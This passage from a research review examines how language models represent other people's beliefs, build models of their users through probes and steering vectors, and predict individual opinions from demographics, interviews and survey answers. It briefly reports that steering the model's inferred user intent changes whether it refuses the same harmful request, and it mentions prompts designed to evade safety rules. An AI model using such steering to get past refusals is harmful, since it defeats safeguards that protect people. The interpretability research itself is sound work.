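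The directions that store the colour are almost the same for Anna's belief and for reality. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief had nearly as much effect on answers about reality (87–95%, depending on the model). Another set of directions, at the end of the question, separates the two. When the researchers copied the belief part of this set from a prompt about a different object and colour, the model answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be, even though it would otherwise have given the real one. It never answered with the colour from the other prompt.

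Steele and colleagues found the belief-selecting directions with distributed alignment search, which can find directions that change the output even if the model doesn't normally use them. To rule this out, they removed the directions while the model ran normally. In OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

A probe on the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the colour was believed or real. From this probe alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that word, but the interventions show that the question determines which colour the model retrieves. The prompts are very simple, though, and mostly involve one believer. Choosing between Anna's belief and Ben's would also require something like the lookbacks.

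### The model's picture of its user

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user's views matter too, though the text may never describe the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a user model as the inferences that a language model makes about the user during their interaction. For example, a model might infer that a user who enjoys lifting heavy weights is male.

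*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such inferences in Llama 2 Chat 13B. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied Chinese jokes.) The researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to predict these attributes from Llama's activations. They also steered Llama along related directions while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers fitted, for example, a female user and which fitted a male user, so guessing would be right half the time.

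In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words and short letter sequences, with no language model.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Wording alone | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Classifiers that only count words predict each attribute about as well as the probes do, so the probes' accuracy is no evidence that the model infers anything about its users. When Garg trained these classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama 2, their accuracy fell to 76–90%, so they had partly learned GPT-3.5's style rather than the attributes.

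Steering is better evidence, and some of its effects were subtle. The model's first answer to a question about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, the answer was that there were no direct flights. In a user study, a participant asked for a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives and then lowered the status setting, and the new itinerary covered only eight days.

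Chen and colleagues showed the probes' readings to 19 people on a dashboard while they chatted. After six turns, the readings matched the participants' own descriptions 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education, which surprised several participants. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a university degree, nearly all were certainly aged 18–64, and 11 were women.

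### Real conversations and 13 attributes

Invented conversations tend to make a user's attributes obvious. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on real chats and on prompts designed to get around safety rules. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score fell from 0.99 on the cued prompts to 0.43 on these natural texts. Probes trained on the natural texts reached 0.70.

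The researchers labelled those texts with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, education and trust in AI. The probes therefore predict the model's answers about a user, which may be wrong.

Holmov and colleagues also developed a new way to steer these inferences. They compressed the model's activation at the end of a conversation into a vector of 128 numbers. They then added this vector to a copy of the model that was given only the questions, so the vector was the copy's only source of information about the user. They trained the compression until the copy gave the same answers as the model that had been given the conversation.

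Steering with this vector changed 78% of Llama's answers to the intended ones, compared with 21% for steering the full activation and 13% for a random vector. It also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of those changes occur because steering disturbs the model's answers in general, but the model's inferences about a user also seem to be linked to one another. The researchers report that changing the user's apparent intent can change whether the model refuses the same harmful request.

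These directions may not be specific to the user. In one example, changing the user vector changed the protagonist of a story the model wrote. The model may adapt its stories to its readers, but a general gender direction that affects anyone in the text would have the same effect. Asking the model about a third person's gender while steering its representation of the user's gender would help distinguish these explanations.

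### From a stated belief to a worldview

In the false-belief stories, the answer is always in the text. Once the model has worked out whose belief the question is about, it only has to retrieve a word such as "coffee". But a person's worldview also includes opinions they haven't stated. If the text says only that Bob opposes a new tax and Carla supports it, the model can't retrieve their views on border controls. It would have to infer them by combining each person's stated opinion with what it has learned about which beliefs go together.

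Researchers could extend the lookback experiments to test this. Bob and Carla would each state a few opinions, and the researchers would ask the model for Carla's view on a new issue. They would then patch the ordering IDs so that the lookup leads to Bob's opinions instead. If the answer changed to the one the model gives for Bob, the model would be drawing on the opinions it had stored for each person. If it stayed the same, the model might be relying on something else, such as what it associates with the name "Carla".

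User models go beyond what the text states, but only in broad categories. Chen and colleagues' four attributes allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 different profiles. A million users would average almost 14,000 per profile, and people with the same profile won't all laugh at the same jokes or vote the same way. Holmov and colleagues' 128-number vector could in principle distinguish far more people. But it is trained only to reproduce answers about 13 attributes, so training doesn't encourage it to preserve tastes or opinions that don't affect those answers.

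## How well do models predict what one person thinks?

People of the same age, gender, education and party still disagree. A model can correctly predict how such a group splits without correctly predicting which side each member takes, so a good score for a group is weak evidence of how well the model predicts any one member.

### Matching a group and predicting its members

Suppose 80 of a party's 100 members hold the party's view on some issue and 20 dissent. A predictor given only each person's party should predict the party's view for everyone. It will be right about 80 people and wrong about all 20 dissenters.

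Another predictor assigns the party's view to 80 members and dissent to 20, but picks the 20 at random. On average, it correctly labels 64 of the 80 loyal members and 4 of the 20 dissenters.

| Predictor | Simulated split | Right overall | Right about dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's view for everyone | 100–0 | 80 | 0 |
| Dissent assigned at random | 80–20 | 68 | 4 |

The predictor that matches the group perfectly is right about fewer people. A predictor needs information that distinguishes the dissenters from everyone else to match the group and also predict individuals well.

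*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulates the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. The researchers gave four OpenAI models ten characteristics of each of 3,880 survey respondents, such as age, district, income and interest in politics. The models estimated each person's probability of voting and of choosing each party. The researchers added up these probabilities to predict the parties' vote shares, and report a low average error.

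This doesn't show that the models knew how any respondent voted. A model could reproduce the result exactly by giving every respondent the national vote shares as probabilities, and these models learned from data that extends past the election. The researchers therefore asked for the result without describing a respondent, as a comparison. They rely on errors in the individual predictions cancelling out, and don't assume that those predictions are accurate.

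### What a second opinion adds

Suppose the predictor also knows each party member's view on a second issue, where 20 of the 100 dissent too. If dissent on the two issues is unrelated, 4 of these 20 also dissent on the first issue. That is 20%, the same share as in the whole party, so the best prediction for everyone is still the party's view.

If 14 of the 20 dissent on both issues, the predictor should guess dissent for all 20 and the party's view for the other 80. It is then right about 88 people (14 + 74), including 14 of the 20 dissenters.

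| People who dissent on both issues | Correlation | Right overall | Right about dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 80 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.63 | 88 | 14 |

In the middle row, people who dissent on the second issue are twice as likely as the average member to dissent on the first. But their probability of dissent is still only 40%, so no prediction changes. In general, if a share p of the members (less than half) dissents on each issue, the second opinion changes predictions only when the correlation exceeds

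(0.5 − p)/(1 − p).

This threshold is 0.375 if 20% dissent and about 0.17 if 40% do. As a rough comparison, Converse found an average association of 0.23 between the US public's opinions on different domestic issues, and some of that comes from party. So one extra opinion will rarely identify a dissenter on a lopsided issue, although several together might.

### Demographics or earlier opinions?

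*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, from November 2025, compares the two kinds of information directly. It uses votes from Debate.org, the website behind the belief space described earlier. The researchers kept 5,775 users with at least five votes each, which gave about 119,000 beliefs. The oldest 80% of each user's beliefs served as background, and the models had to predict the newest 20%. The researchers removed background beliefs worded very similarly to a test belief.

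Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters made the predictions without fine-tuning on the votes. In one example, the background describes a 23-year-old libertarian and agnostic man who thinks people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model must predict whether he agrees that explaining the creation of the universe requires a God.

The table gives macro F1 scores, for which random guessing would yield about 50%.

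| Model | Both | Earlier beliefs | Demographics | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 63.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.4% | 61.2% | 59.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 60.7% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 56.3% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 53.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
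| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 51.9% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 53.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| Average | 57.8% | 56.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% |

Demographics and earlier beliefs improved predictions about equally, and combining them added little. The two kinds of information probably overlap a great deal, since a few votes on debates about God can reveal a person's religion.

Demographics alone substantially improved predictions about politics, religion and society, and adding a person's earlier beliefs helped little. For sports and entertainment, earlier beliefs improved predictions but demographics hardly did. The researchers conclude that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity.

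However, the "demographics" include how users described their own politics and religion. Labels such as "libertarian" and "agnostic" summarise a user's beliefs, while the earlier votes only sample them and may include few on the topic in question. It isn't surprising that a summary of someone's politics predicts their political opinions well. Repeating the test with only age, gender, education, income and ethnicity would show how well background alone predicts opinions.

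Even the best score, 63.5%, is modest. The scores also combine typical and atypical members of each group, so they don't show whether earlier beliefs helped the models identify dissenters.

### Real details and invented ones

Opinions closely related to the question can help much more. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict how 100 people had answered four health survey questions. They first gave it 33 mostly demographic facts about each person, then 30 more about their health habits and beliefs.

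| Question | Share giving the most common answer | Accuracy with 33 facts | Accuracy with 63 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the benefits of childhood vaccines outweigh the risks? | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Do the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines outweigh the risks? | 68% | 82% | 88% |
| Should public schools require vaccination? | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| Are medical treatments worth their cost? | 51% | 59% | 75% |

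With only 100 people, gains of five or six points could be due to chance, but the 16-point gain on the last question is less likely to be. For childhood vaccines, predictions based on the first 33 facts were no better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The extra facts raised the F1 score on that question from 0.60 to 0.85, which suggests that GPT-4.1 began to identify some of the people who doubted the vaccines.

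Li and Yao also had GPT-4.1 predict the votes of 2,882 people in the 2024 US presidential election from facts such as income, education and race, but not party. It was right 61.0% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a logistic regression. Always predicting a vote for Kamala Harris would have been right about 53% of the time.

Details invented by a language model don't have the same value, because they contain no information about a real person. Li and Yao simulated voters in nine states. When the prompts gave only race, age, sex and state, GPT-4.1 predicted the winner correctly in eight states, but its vote shares were less accurate. It predicted that 98.2% of Californians would vote for Harris, when 58.7% did, and that every Black voter would support her, when 83% did. When another model added details such as income and marital status, the predictions of the winner were correct in only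 five states.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with about a million simulated people. The more of a persona's description a language model had written, the further left the simulated vote shifted. In one simulation of the 2024 election that used the most detailed descriptions, every state voted Democratic.

Personas can also draw on records of real behaviour. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. They then measured what share of the simulated answers would have to change to match a real group's answers. On the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, this share was 15.1% for prompts that stated one demographic attribute, such as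 "You are male". It was 16.3% for personas from shopping histories, and 16.9% both for personas from film reviews and for prompts with no information about the group.

Across five surveys, personas built from unrelated data rarely did better than demographics. One reason is that Claude had to guess people's demographics from their behaviour, so it put some personas in the wrong group. Results improved when the researchers supplied the true demographics. Personas built from answers to the same survey predicted answers to its other questions better when more answers were known. These tests compare only groups, so they don't show whether a shopping history predicts the shopper's own opinions.

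### Interviews with 1,000 people

A long interview contains much more information about a person than a list of attributes does. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. (This is not the Park who studied the linear representation hypothesis.) A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person.

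The first results, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. As Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* explains, the simulations matched people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The score is therefore

share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers people repeat.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts simulations that used only demographics at about 70% on the same scale.

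The current version of the paper repeats the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the unscaled figures for 150 GSS questions. The last column shows those figures divided by 79.5%, which is people's own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Scaled by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
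| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Scaling makes every method look good, since even giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. Demographics add only about one percentage point to that baseline before scaling, much as knowing only people's party added little in the example. The interview and survey answers together add 13.5 points, which is good evidence that the simulations capture differences between individuals.

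A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who answers "agree" to a question 80% of the time gives the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A predictor that always says "agree" is right 80% of the time, so its scaled score is 80% / 68%, or 118%.

The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone is a student, one can infer that they probably have no workplace supervisor. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript. It was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the simulations relied mainly on what people said rather than how they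 said it.

The interview and survey answers did not improve predictions for economic games in which people made choices about real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model that answers questions as a real person, using extensive information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

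To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. They also computed the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
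|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which is not statistically significant, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the model predicts 3 for both from demographics, it is off by one point each time. If it predicts 3 and 5 from the full information, it is still off by one point each time but ranks the two people correctly.

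Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the best setting for GPT-4.1 reached only 0.232.

These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues' success with the GSS, but the difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the studies' different models and measures. Much of the GSS covers subjects that came up in the interviews or in other survey answers, such as politics, religion and family. The new studies often asked about things that the twins' background information hardly covered, such as algorithms in hiring. The interviews also did not help with the economic games, which fits this explanation. Prediction seems to depend more on how relevant the information about a person is than on how much of it the model has.

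Predictions of personality test scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models can predict people's scores with a low average error while staying close to the scores typical of the population. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of distinguishing between individuals, but only to a limited extent.

### Stereotypes and lost variety

The twins' answers were closer to demographic stereotypes than to real people's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.252 from the real people's answers, but by 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic information. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

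Richer information can reduce this problem when it is relevant. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person on 61% of GSS answers and with a generic simulation on 75%. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the real person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%. The spread of the simulated answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

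If the aim is to predict individuals, predictions should vary less than people's answers do. When a predictor knows little about people, its best guesses stay close to the average. If its predictions correlate with people's answers at r, the squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. At r = 0.2, predictions that varied as much as people's answers would look more realistic as a group but be less accurate for individuals.

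Bang and colleagues restore variety by giving simulated people fixed disagreements with their party. Simulated people who rarely follow politics dissent on more issues, so dissent on one issue is somewhat correlated with dissent on others. But the researchers draw each disagreement at random, without using the real respondent's opinions. The simulated party can therefore have the right number of dissenters but the wrong people dissenting, as with the predictor that picked 20 members at random. Bang and colleagues say that they match populations rather than individuals.

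They also had to name every issue in the prompt, because a stated disagreement on one issue did not carry over to issues the prompt left out. A model that treats each disagreement separately can't use one to predict another, even where the two are correlated.

### Predicting people who label text

Annotators, the people who label texts for researchers, often disagree about whether a remark is hateful or sarcastic. Researchers usually keep only the majority's label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on modelling the disagreement, and describe three main approaches:

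- *Reliability models* assume that each text has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong.
- *Separate outputs* let a model share its representation of the text across annotators but learn a different classifier for each one.
- *Annotator vectors* represent each person by a vector, much like the humour vectors built from people's favourite words. The model combines this vector with the text's vector to predict the person's label, which works even with thousands of annotators who have each labelled few texts.

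Telling a model which annotator it is predicting can considerably improve its predictions. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) report results for 1,120 tweets about Brexit that six people had labelled for hate speech. A model that received only the text reached an F1 score of 68.6%, while one that also received a code identifying the annotator reached 77.6%. In a collection of abusive conversations with chatbots, where annotators agreed more, the code raised the score only from 85.9% to 88.5%.

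The code contains no demographic information, so the model learns what the code represents from that person's other labels. Whether demographics would help depends on the task. According to Xu and Jurgens, racial and political attitudes correlate with judgements of toxic language, but demographics do not consistently explain disagreements about sentiment. They also report that adding demographics to models may improve them only a little. In research they cite, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

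Personas are a poor substitute for the annotators. Sarumi and colleagues had Llama 2 13B label the same texts using descriptions of the annotators. On the Brexit tweets, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among people but 0.58–0.81 among the personas, depending on the sampling temperature. Models trained on the personas' labels did better without an annotator code (72.2%) than with one (69.4%), which suggests there were few individual differences to learn. In the chatbot conversations, the labels of seven of the eight human annotators aligned with those of the same persona, a white British woman. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may distinguish personas better.

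One can also group annotators by how they label. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of annotators agreed and clustered those with similar judgements. They report that this improved classification in tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages, compared with using the majority's label or modelling each annotator separately. But they scored the predictions against the majority's label, so the improvement doesn't show that clusters help predict what a particular annotator thinks.

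Inconsistency also limits how accurate such predictions can be. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Suppose that there are two possible labels and that people give their usual label with probability q each time. They then repeat themselves with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75,

which makes q about 0.85. A model that knew everyone's usual label would still be wrong about 15% of the time.

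### Predictions from activations

All the survey simulations above use the answers that models give. A probe can instead predict a person's opinion from the model's activations. Kim and colleagues did this for members of Congress, but these are public figures, and most of the probes' success could come from detecting their party.

For ordinary people, the closest comparison between activations and prompted answers comes from the belief space, whose vectors predicted votes on Debate.org more accurately than a prompted Llama 2 did. But the encoder that produced those vectors was a different model from Llama 2 and had been trained on other people's votes, so the result does not show that activations predict a person's views better than answers do.

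A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't show. In the sentiment experiments, a probe on a small Llama model classified reviews far more accurately than the model's answers did. Similarly, a model might represent signs in an interview that a person disagrees with their group, but still give the group's typical answer.

Researchers could test this with Park and colleagues' interviews by training a probe on the model's activations and some participants' answers, then predicting the other participants' answers. The probe would have to do better than other methods that also learn from participants' answers, since training on answers improves accuracy by itself. Such training raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B on the GSS from 69.0% to 75.2%. Decision trees that used only demographics and other survey answers, without a language model, reached 72.6%.
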